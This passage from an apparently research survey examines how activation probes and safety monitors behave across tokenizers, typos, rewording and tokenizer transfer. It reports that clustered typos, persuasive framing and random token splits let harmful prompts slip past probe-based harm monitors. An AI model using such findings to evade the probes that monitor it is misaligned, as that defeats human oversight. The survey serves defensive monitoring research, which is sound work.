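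The SAE for Evo 2 has 32,768 latents, some of which respond to much larger structures, such as genes and promoters. ScienceBlog reports that some also respond to the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep, and introns, the parts they cut out. One latent responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that latent on new genomes. It responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task.

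There is less evidence from models with longer tokens. *Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* reports that GROVER's token embeddings capture each token's letters and length, so they partly describe the vocabulary. *Genome-Factory* (2025) offers an SAE for GenomeOcean, a next-token model with BPE, and relates the SAE's latents to properties such as sequence length and the presence of a motif, but describes this as an initial step. In DNAMotifTokenizer's model, motif tokens influenced predictions of cell type more than 3-mers did. However, longer tokens contain more information, so this would probably happen even if the model had no special understanding of motifs.

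### Reading frame and offset

To interpret a gene, a model has to identify its reading frame, meaning where each codon begins. GENERator seems to do this. After it was fine-tuned on two protein families, 99.9% of the genes it generated could be translated into protein without an early stop or a shift in the frame. A random sequence of 100 codons has less than a 1% chance of avoiding an early stop, because three of the 64 codons mean "stop".

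6-mer tokens make it easier for a model to write genes without early stop codons. If a gene starts at a token boundary, every token is two whole codons, and the model can just avoid tokens with a stop codon in either half. It doesn't need a feature for the reading frame, whereas a single-letter model has to track its position within the codon as it writes.

None of these SAE studies separates the reading frame from the token offset. Running one gene through a 6-mer model at all six offsets could separate them. A latent for a particular token would mostly stop activating when the offset changed. A latent for whether tokens line up with codons would be active at two offsets, three letters apart, and a latent for a biological property such as "this is a gene" should stay active at all six.

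### Probes for dangerous genes

In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained safety probes on a DNA model to find genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Because DNA models also represent which group of organisms a sequence comes from, a probe might learn to recognise resistant species instead of resistance genes. To prevent this, the researchers paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, usually of similar length and composition, and tested the probes on new genomes.

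| Probe on layer 26 of Evo 2 | Target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all letters | Resistance | 0.888 |
| Attention, which learns how much weight to give each letter | Resistance | 0.977 |
| Linear, on short simulated reads | Resistance | 0.898 |
| Linear, averaged over all letters | Virulence (ability to cause disease) | 0.833 |

Averaging probably dilutes the signal, as it can in byte-level models. A typical gene in this test was about 1,000 letters long, and the average included up to 2,000 more on each side, so the gene might supply only a fifth of it. The attention probe can give the rest little weight, though it was also trained on a different kind of label. SAE latents were less consistent than either probe.

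The result on short reads may depend on Evo 2's tokenizer. Sequencing machines produce fragments of a few hundred letters that start at arbitrary points, and the simulation also added, dropped and changed some letters. With non-overlapping 6-mers, the starting point of each read would determine which of six ways it was split into tokens, and an added or dropped letter would shift the rest of the read to a different split. A probe trained on one of these splits might fail on the other five.

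No one appears to have trained a probe on one DNA model and used it on another with different tokens, but researchers have compared such models on the same task. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* takes activations from the Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2 for 10,000-letter stretches of DNA. For each stretch, the Nucleotide Transformer produces about 1,670 activations of 1,024 numbers, and Evo 2 produces 10,000 activations of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe for one model has the wrong number of weights for the other.

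Even with a way to translate between the two, the models would differ in more than their tokens. The Nucleotide Transformer is a masked model, so its activations include information from both sides of a position, while Evo 2's include only what came before. The models in Wu and colleagues' tokenizer comparison would suit the experiment better, because they share their design, dataset and training objective. Their positions would also be easy to match, since every 6-mer ends at a letter that has its own activation in the single-letter model.

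## Does a probe still work when the same request is typed or split differently?

A probe's weights stay fixed after training, but the activations it reads change with the input. A user can misspell or reword a request without changing its meaning. The same text can also be split into tokens in a non-canonical way, meaning one the tokenizer wouldn't normally produce. Misspelling a word usually changes its tokens as well as its letters, so only a new split of identical text isolates the effect of tokenization. Most of the evidence concerns misspelling and rewording, and how much worse a probe performs depends heavily on which activations it reads.

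### Where a probe reads

The simplest probe reads one activation, usually at the last token of the user's message, because that activation can carry information about the whole message. Other designs combine several positions. A window probe averages the last few activations, and a pooled probe uses every token in the message. Write *v*(*t*) for the score that the probe's weights give to token *t*. Mean pooling averages these scores, maximum pooling takes the highest, and attention pooling gives each token a learned weight α(*t*):

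score = Σₜ α(*t*) *v*(*t*),  α(*t*) = exp(*q* · *h*(*t*)) / Σₛ exp(*q* · *h*(*s*))

Training adjusts the vector *q* so that informative tokens get more weight.

Suppose a message has 40 tokens, and a spelling error lowers *v*(*t*) by 4 at one token only. The table shows how far the probe's score falls if the attention weights stay the same.

| Design | Error at the last token only | Errors at every second token |
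|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4 | 0 or 4 |
| Average of the last 16 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average of all 40 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Attention | 4 × the last token's weight | 4 × the total weight of the affected tokens |
| Maximum | 0, unless the last token scored highest | 0, if the highest-scoring token has no error |

### What a typo does to an activation

Real errors also affect later tokens. David and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words. Replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at the token with the typo by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, but hardly changed the activation's length.

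A large rotation is expected at that position because the model starts from a different token embedding there. A probe at the end of the message is affected only by how much of the change carries over to that point. About ten tokens after the typo, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size.

An activation of length *R* that rotates by an angle θ moves a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2). A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of *w*. The table gives the rotation at the marker that ends the user's message, in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. The distances are calculated from the angles.

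| Change | Tokens before the marker | Rotation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 *R* |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06 *R* |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 *R* |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 *R* |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° | 0.59 *R* |

Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotates the activation about three-quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt does. Changes also have a larger effect in short messages, because too little text follows for the effect to fade. When errors turned "France" into "Crance" in a question about the country's capital, the activation at the end rotated by 44.2°, although the model still answered "Paris".

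### Clustered and scattered errors

To test the effect, David and colleagues trained several probe designs on 168,440 messages from 29 datasets, about a third of them malicious. They then added two kinds of errors, clustered and scattered. The clustered errors fall mostly near the end of the message and change 3.3 characters on average. They include a typo in the last word, another a few words earlier, a capital letter typed too early and altered final punctuation. The scattered errors are neighbouring-key typos in every second word.

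The clustered errors caused the last-token probe's 12-point drop in recall described earlier, at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, recall fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%. Most scores barely changed, and the median change for malicious messages was zero, but one in twenty of them lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. One in twenty harmless messages gained at least 0.185, which helps explain why a new threshold couldn't restore the original performance.

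| Probe | Recall lost to clustered errors (points) | Recall lost to scattered errors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Small network, attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Small network, maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The last-token probe loses more recall to three clustered errors than to typos in half the words, because the clustered errors change the text right before the token it reads. A small network that reads the same position loses 12.5 points, no better than the linear probe. Averaging over all tokens protects against a few errors but not many, because it gives damaged tokens the same weight as the rest. Attention and maximum pooling hold up reasonably well in both tests.

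David and colleagues argue that these errors confuse the probe while the model still understands the request. Their explanation fits the clustered errors better than the scattered ones. Another language model judged 82% to 96% of the responses equivalent with and without clustered errors, depending on the model and type of request, compared with 50% to 76% for scattered errors. The clustered errors are a stress test, and the researchers don't claim that real users make this combination of mistakes.

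### Reading a few tokens later

A typo's effect fades over later tokens, so a probe can avoid most of it by reading further past the typo. David and colleagues add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activation at its end. The system then discards the added text so that it doesn't affect the model's reply. The model keeps its intermediate results for the message, so it has to process only the extra tokens, which takes less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

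They retrained the linear probe at the new position and compared it with a probe trained on messages that contained random typing errors.

| Method | Recall without errors | Recall with clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Training on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reading after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Reading the probe at a later position works best here, and the developer doesn't have to predict which errors users will make. Scattered errors would be harder to avoid this way because they change words throughout the message.

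A later position may also change what the probe measures. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the fixed markers before the reply, in 15 models. It uses Latent Guard, a published monitor that checks whether an activation is closer in direction to the average for harmful prompts or to the average for harmless ones.

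Among harmful prompts that other models refused equally often, Latent Guard's score at the instruction's last token poorly predicted whether the model itself would refuse (AUROC 0.59). The score at the last marker was a better predictor (AUROC 0.76). A monitor at the later position partly measures the model's own decision, so it may miss harmful requests that the model would answer. David and colleagues add text between these two positions, but no one appears to have checked whether that text also makes the probe's score depend more on the model's decision.

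### New datasets and new wording

Unfamiliar text lowers recall much more than typos do. David and colleagues trained their probes on 28 of the 29 datasets, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. On the seven datasets with both harmless and malicious messages, the last-token probe's average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 38.9% before they added typos. Clustered typos reduced it by 3.5 points. This average understates the effect because recall was already close to zero on some datasets. On one dataset where it started at 93.5%, it fell to 85.4%.

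Reading after the added text raised recall on unfamiliar datasets to 47.2%, but clustered typos then lowered it by 4.5 points. Recall was still higher with this method, but the method no longer reduced the loss from typos.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy. Probes for malicious input were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes this to the probes having learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

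Rewording familiar kinds of request also has a large effect. Mishra and colleagues tested probes on 2,248 prompts reworded with changes such as slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and alarming words in harmless requests. On ordinary prompts, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The table shows medians across the 15 models for the reworded prompts. In the last column, each detector's false-alarm rate is set to the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, typically 4.5%.

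| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, last marker before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 32% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 | 24% |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

Latent Guard had 100 training examples per class here, while the linear probe and the two text classifiers had 2,000. Neither text classifier uses the model's activations, yet the one based on sentence embeddings does about as well as the linear probe. The linear probe is clearly better only on persuasive framing, where its AUROC is 0.11 higher.

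Misspelling seems to be a small part of the problem. Slang, misspellings and similar surface changes together lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.08, and by only 0.02 when it was trained on 2,000 examples per class. Persuasive framing lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, and more training data didn't eliminate the drop.

### Is the information still there?

When a fixed probe fails, the model may still represent the property in a slightly different direction, and a new probe trained on the altered text could recover it. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and trained new probes on each altered set. They compared the probes' AUROC with the text's average perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts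 the text less well.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. AUROC fell as the text became less predictable, even though the probes had been trained on the same kind of text. At least some of the information the probes needed was therefore missing or harder to extract.

The size of the effect varied a great deal between models, although Haller and colleagues conclude that it happens whatever the model. On the simple statements, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B. Across four datasets, Gemma-3-4B's slopes ranged from −0.10 to 0.29, so its probes hardly degraded. Perplexity isn't the whole explanation, because translation lowered AUROC without making the text less predictable.

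They also tested the probes on exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. AUROC was higher on these questions but declined about as steeply as on the full set, with slopes of −0.67 and −0.53. A correct answer to a familiar question therefore doesn't guarantee that the model represents the truth robustly. But they selected these questions by the model's answers to the original versions, so the model may have answered some of the altered versions incorrectly.

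### Same letters, different split

We can't tell from these experiments how much of the damage comes from tokenization. David and colleagues measured the 43° to 56° rotation only on typos that didn't change the word's number of tokens, so that range doesn't include the effect of splitting a word into more pieces. The number of tokens could change in their probe tests, but they didn't separate the effect of the new split from the effect of the new spelling. The closest thing in their table to a test of re-splitting is a missing space, which can change the next word's tokens without changing its letters. It rotated the final activation slightly less than a typo did.

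In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B the same coding problems in canonical and random splits. They measured how far the activation at the last token moved, but didn't test a probe. During pretraining, the average shift shrank in the early and middle layers but didn't disappear, and it grew in the last layer. Typos produced the same pattern. The last layer differs from the one before only by a rescaling step, so the growth may partly reflect the change of scale.

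Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) appear to have published the only test of a safety probe on such text, in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, using only canonical splits. A second probe sorted harmful prompts into six topics. They then tested both probes, without retraining, on 63 new harmful prompts in random splits with many extra tokens. The counts below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

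| Probe | Correct with canonical split | Correct with random split |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 63 of 63 (100%) | 38 of 63 (60%) |
| Topic | 48 of 63 (76%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |

Changing only the split made the first probe label 25 harmful prompts as harmless. The topic probe also got worse, though it stayed well above the 35% accuracy it would get by always choosing the largest topic. The new split therefore affects more than the model's tendency to refuse.

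Small changes to the split lower accuracy much less. In an earlier run, accuracy was 98.7% when only one or two tokens were split. It was 81.2% with random splits from a method that produced 3.6 times the usual number of tokens on the researchers' training prompts. Splits found by deliberate search lower accuracy more than random ones do.

Several features of the test limit what it can show about other monitors:

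- Wolf and colleagues read the last marker before the reply, where the activation reflects the model's decision to refuse. Some of the errors may therefore be cases in which the model had become less inclined to refuse, and a probe at the end of the instruction might still have recognised the harm.
- They report accuracy at a fixed threshold, without AUROC or a false-alarm rate. If the new split lowered the scores of harmless prompts as well, a lower threshold might recover some of the loss.
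- They tested probes only on OLMo-2-7B, which copes less well with random splits than Qwen-2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, so probes on those models might be more robust.

Ordinary users can't choose a non-canonical split, so the problem arises mainly when someone runs the model themselves or uses an interface that accepts token IDs.

Training the model can make its activations depend less on the split. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B to respond to randomly split prompts as the original model responds to canonically split ones. They then trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model's activations on canonically split prompts. Probe accuracy on random splits rose from 81.2% before fine-tuning to 100% when the fine-tuning prompts included harmful requests, and to 88.5% when they were all harmless.

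## Can a trained model be given a new tokenizer without losing its features?

A new tokenizer can change the tokens of every prompt, not just one that is split unusually. Developers usually replace a trained model's tokenizer to make the model faster in a language that the old tokenizer cuts into many small pieces. Current methods keep most of the model's benchmark performance, often without changing any layer after the embeddings. But similar answers don't guarantee similar activations, and no one appears to have published a test of the same probe before and after a tokenizer change. The best evidence comes from other components that researchers carried over from the old model.

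### How a transfer works

The developer first chooses a new vocabulary, either by adding tokens to the old one or by replacing it. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports that Pythia recovered 98% of its average benchmark performance with Gemma's tokenizer, even though the two models' vocabularies overlap by only 6%.

The new tokens then need embeddings. A common starting point, which *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes, is the average of the old tokens that spell the new one:

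*e*_new(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σₛ *e*_old(*s*)

Here *s* runs over the *n* old tokens that make up *t*. If "palatable" used to be split into "pal", "at" and "able", its new embedding starts as the average of their three embeddings. None of the three means "tasty", so the average probably doesn't either. The old model had to build that meaning by combining the fragments in its early layers.

Further training improves these embeddings, and the developer can either freeze the other layers or train them too. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that larger changes to the vocabulary generally need more training. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) found that training only the embedding and output tables was ineffective, even with 500 billion tokens. Newer methods get better results with the other layers frozen by training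 the embeddings on a more specific target than next-token prediction.

Freezing the layers also matters for a probe, because training them may change what the probe's direction represents. Frozen layers still process their input in the same way, and only the input changes.

### Matching the old model's attention

*Token Distillation* (2025) trains each new token's embedding so that a frozen model produces the same later activations as it did with the old fragments. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) instead matches the output of attention, the step through which new tokens affect the rest of the text. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens it reads.

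Suppose attention gives "for", "m" and "ula" a weight of 1/3 each. If a new tokenizer joins the first two into "form" and attention still weights all tokens equally, the weight on "ula" rises to 1/2. This changes the output of attention even though the text is the same.

Write *A*ᵢⱼ for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *v*ⱼ for the vector that position *j* supplies. The output of attention is then:

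*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

To compare the two tokenizers, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl cut the text into the shortest segments that don't cut through a token of either one. In this example the segments are "form" and "ula". The old model's contribution from "form" is the sum of its contributions from "for" and "m", or ⅓*v*(for) + ⅓*v*(m). Write *c*ᵢₖ for what segment *k* contributes to the output at the end of segment *i* in the old model, and *c*′ᵢₖ for the same quantity in the new one. Training minimises the average squared difference over all *m*(*m* + 1)/2 pairs of segments:

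loss = 2/(*m*(*m* + 1)) Σᵢ Σₖ≤ᵢ ‖*c*ᵢₖ − *c*′ᵢₖ‖²

They apply this loss at one layer, a quarter to a third of the way through the network, and train only the new tokens' embeddings. The rest of the model, including the old tokens' embeddings, stays frozen.

The main test added more than 80,000 tokens to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 12B to improve its coverage of Ukrainian. The average token in Ukrainian text grew from 2.98 to 4.44 characters. The table shows results in Ukrainian. Accuracy is for reading and knowledge questions, and the other columns give BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

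| Method | Accuracy | Average BLEU, translation and summaries | BLEU, long documents into Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 78.2% | 12.7 | 14.4 |
| Averages of similar old tokens, no training | 43.0% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Same, then next-token training of the embeddings | 73.8% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Token Distillation | 71.1% | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Attention matching | 77.3% | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Attention matching recovered 99% of the original accuracy and 93% of the average BLEU score after seven hours of training. Despite these averages, the model was weaker at writing Ukrainian, which requires it to produce the new tokens. On long documents, its score for translation into Ukrainian fell by 39%, although it rose on a second test where all the scores were low. Smaller models lost more. Across four other languages, the method recovered 57% of the average BLEU score in Gemma 3 4B and 67% in Qwen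 3 4B.

### What attention matching means for a probe

The loss compares old and new activity inside the model, but Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl report only benchmark results, so we don't know how much difference remains. Even a perfect match at the chosen layer wouldn't guarantee the same probe score, because attention supplies only part of the activation that a probe reads.

Probes on early layers are probably the most at risk from a change of tokenizer. When Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl matched the attention outputs of all first five layers in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on Ukrainian reading questions was 35%, compared with 60% when they matched only the fifth. Matching the earlier layers may lower accuracy because the old model is still combining fragments of a word there, while the new model starts with the whole word.

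Because the old embeddings and all the layers stay frozen, any text that the new tokenizer splits as before produces identical activations, and an old probe gives it the same score. In other texts, the activations are identical up to the first token that differs. The change mainly affects the languages that get new tokens. In a version of Gemma 3 4B with new tokens for five languages, accuracy on English reading questions was 80.3% before the new embeddings were trained and 80.7% afterwards. Accuracy in Swahili rose from 25.6%, about the level of guessing, to 54.7%.

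### New tokens from the model's own activations

The activation at the last fragment of a word can often stand in for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues used this to add words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary:

1. They take the activation at the word's last fragment from the earliest layer where the model can repeat the whole word from it. If no layer works, they leave the word out.
2. They rotate this activation into the space of the embeddings, using a rotation fitted to words that already have their own tokens. This gives a first embedding *ê*.
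3. They adjust it to *e* = *ê* + *Wê*, where all the new words share the matrix *W*.

The output table gets new entries in the same way. Training on 20 million tokens changes only the two adjustment matrices. The results table shows how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right.

| Text | Original vocabulary | New embeddings from averages | New embeddings from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
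| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The new vocabulary encoded the texts in 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens. The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text per token.

The network stays frozen here too, but its first layer receives the whole word at once, so the early activations must differ from those at the old fragments. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure whether the later activations match.

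### Do old adapters still work?

In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to predict a single embedding for a new token from the old embeddings of the pieces that spell it. They trained it on a new random tokenizer at every step while keeping the language model's layers frozen. The hypernetwork can then produce embeddings for a tokenizer it was not trained on.

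One test used adapters, which are small trained modules inside a model. The adapters were trained in XLM-R, a multilingual model, with its original tokenizer, to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. The researchers then gave XLM-R a new tokenizer for each of 13 languages and left the adapters unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.2%. It fell further, to 68.4%, when they instead set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of its old pieces.

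This is the closest published result to a test of a probe, because an adapter, like a probe, applies fixed weights to activations. It suggests the directions the adapters depend on kept most of their meaning. But unlike probes, adapters also change the activations they read, and their accuracy is only weak evidence of a probe's recall at a low false-alarm rate.

The method worked less well on Mistral-7B, a model that generates text. Switching to GPT-2's tokenizer lowered its average score on English benchmarks from 76.9% to 73.0%, and further training of the whole model on about 800 million tokens raised it to 74.9%. Switching to a Russian tokenizer without further training lowered accuracy on Russian knowledge questions from 49.9% to 35.1%. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) later improved the hypernetwork by training it to imitate the original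 model's predictions, which raised accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions from 67.5% to 74.0%.

Minixhofer and colleagues also found that a token shared by both tokenizers may need a new embedding. When they kept GPT-2's vocabulary but changed the rule for splitting text, the model's loss with its original embeddings rose from 0.930 to 1.005 bits per character. With the hypernetwork's embeddings, the loss under the new rule was 0.964. Copying the old embeddings keeps the input the same for a probe, but may not be best for the model.

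### From subwords to bytes

In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, into a grouped byte-level model. They reused the old model's layers as the large network and added small new layers to process bytes. They also trained a boundary predictor to end each group where the old tokenizer would end a token. The predictor uses the next byte as well, because the choice between "Wor" and "World" can depend on what follows "Wor". It is more than 99% accurate, so the large network gets nearly the same units as before.

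The large network stays frozen in the first stage of training. The new layers learn to produce vectors that lead to the same activations after four of its layers as the old embeddings do:

loss = ‖*M*₄(new vectors) − *M*₄(old embeddings)‖

*M*₄ stands for the first four layers. Matching the vectors after these layers worked much better than matching them at the network's input, since similar inputs can lead to different activations later. For the same reason, a close match after four layers doesn't guarantee one at a later layer where a probe might be applied. The researchers also compared the new vectors directly with the old model's representations, using cosine distance, but they did this after the first stage, before any change to the large network.

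The second stage trains every layer on 39.3 billion tokens, with no term in the loss to keep activations close to the old ones. To test whether earlier training of Olmo would still work on Bolmo, the researchers added the weight changes from an instruction-tuned version of Olmo:

new weights = Bolmo + (tuned Olmo − base Olmo)

Bolmo's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the tuned Olmo. If the second stage had thoroughly rearranged the activation space, these weight changes would probably have failed, so some of the old directions seem to have survived. The method doesn't always work, because the tuned layers must also be compatible with the base model's embeddings.

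Conversion is harder if the whole network has to run on single bytes. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B lost about 21 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when retrained to use bytes. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) presents a method that converts a 27-billion-parameter model to single bytes without grouping them. The old embedding table already has rows for all 256 byte values, so all the difficulty is in the further training. Such a conversion is a much bigger change for a probe than Bolmo's, because the large network no longer gets units like the old tokens.

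### What a direct test would need

The table compares the evidence for the main methods.

| Method | Old model's layers | Old and new activations | Old components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matching | Frozen | Attention outputs compared in the loss | Not tested |
| Tokens from the model's own activations | Frozen | Not compared | Not tested |
| Hypernetwork | Frozen | Not compared | Adapters mostly work |
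| Bolmo, first stage | Frozen | Compared after four layers in the loss; distance measured for the input vectors | Not tested |
| Bolmo, second stage | Trained | Not compared | Instruction tuning works on one test |

Any of the frozen models would allow a simple, direct test. Researchers could train a probe with the old tokenizer, then run the same harmful and harmless texts through the model with each tokenizer and compare the probe's scores at the points where both tokenizers end a token. The layers are identical, so any difference would come from the new tokens and their embeddings. Repeating the test after further training would show how much changes in the layers add to that difference.

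### New tokenizers in new releases

Developers also change tokenizers between releases of commercial models. Anthropic introduced a new one with Claude Opus 4.7, which became generally available on April 16, 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026). It splits the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6's tokenizer did. Claude Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, which produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's, although Anthropic calls the model a "drop-in replacement". Sonnet 5.5 keeps Sonnet 5's tokenizer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

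These releases may not be tokenizer transfers, since the new models could have been trained from scratch. Moving a probe to a successor also exposes it to changes in training. Even if the activations stay comparable, splitting the same text into 30% more tokens reduces how much of it a probe covers. A probe that averages over the last 16 tokens would cover about as much text as the last 12 did before.

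## How are features matched between models that split text differently?

Two models with different tokenizers usually produce different numbers of activations for the same text, so researchers looking for matching features first have to decide which activations to compare. Most compare only the positions where both models have just finished the same stretch of text. Using this method, one group built a single dictionary of latents that describes four models from different families almost as well as four separate dictionaries do. However, their training method rewards agreement between the models, and the matching leaves out positions inside words, where tokenizers differ most.

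### Matching windows of text

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Their algorithm goes through both token lists from left to right and turns the tokens back into text. If the next token in each list gives the same text, the algorithm pairs those tokens' activations. Otherwise, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. In their example, "1989" is one token in model A and two in model B.

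| Step | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1989 | 198 | No match, so the shorter side gets another token |
| 2 | 1989 | 198, 9 | Match, so the window closes |

The algorithm keeps only the activation at the last token of each window, which is "1989" in model A and "9" in model B. It discards model B's activation at "198", where the model has processed only part of the number.

Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last activation in a window represents the whole window. In Llama-2-7B, the last activation represents the whole word "shown" when the word is split as "sh + own", but not when it is split as "show + n". Window matching would treat both splits as good matches.

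The algorithm failed on eight of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen, and on nine of 1,000 for a second pair, GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. When it fails, it drops the rest of the text. Of the 17 failures, 14 were in chats, and 14 involved special characters such as curly quotation marks, emoji or box-drawing symbols. Several were in Korean or Chinese. These rates are low, but many safety monitors are used on chats, where most of the failures occurred.

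### Averages and character spans

Averaging all the activations in a text avoids the matching problem, because it gives one vector per text for each model. But the average mixes all the features in the text, and the weight it gives each word depends on the tokenizer.

Matching by character span keeps every activation separate. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, used it to translate the stored attention data of one model, the sender, into a form that a model from another family, the receiver, can use. They give each of the sender's tokens a fractional position among the receiver's tokens. If the midpoint *m* of a sender token falls in receiver token *j*, which runs from character *a* to character *b*, then:

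position = *j* + (*m* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*) − ½

Suppose "1989" is token 5 for the receiver, and the sender has "198" and "9". The midpoints of the sender's tokens are 1.5 and 3.5 characters into the receiver's token, so their positions are 5 + 1.5/4 − ½ = 4.875 and 5 + 3.5/4 − ½ = 5.375. A second rule stops a receiver token from using any sender token that ends after it does. If the models swapped roles, the receiver's "198" could not use the sender's "1989", which includes a digit that the receiver hasn't reached yet.

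The translator is a small transformer, so it can combine several sender tokens at each position. It also takes the receiver's own tokens for the document as input. Its success therefore doesn't show that individual features in the two models correspond. Researchers generally need one pair of activations per position to compare features directly, and windows provide those pairs.

### Affine maps

The simplest way to relate two sets of paired activations is an affine map, which multiplies one model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

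*h*_B ≈ *P* *h*_A + *b*

Researchers fit *P* and *b* on unlabelled texts, called anchor texts, that they run through both models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a small and a large model. They added a penalty for any difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back. To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activation into the other model, and used that model's later layers to predict the next token. The table shows the loss per token, where lower is better.

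| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small first, then large | Large first, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predict text, but each does worse than either model alone. The maps therefore preserve much, but not all, of the information the later layers use.

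An affine map can also transfer a probe. If *w* and *c* are the weights and constant of a probe for model A, and *Q* and *d* define the map from B to A, the score on model B is:

*w* · (*Qh*_B + *d*) + *c* = (*Q*ᵀ*w*) · *h*_B + constant

The result is another linear probe, with new weights *Q*ᵀ*w*. Across eight classification datasets, a probe transferred from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Other features transferred less evenly. In the GPT-2 pair, latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

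The two models in each pair share a tokenizer and training data, so Chen and colleagues could pair activations token by token. They found that many features survive a change of model size, but they didn't test a change of tokenizer. Neither did Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They transferred steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from one model to another. They fitted the map between the models to the output vectors of the same tokens in both, so their method depends on a shared vocabulary.

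### Crosscoders

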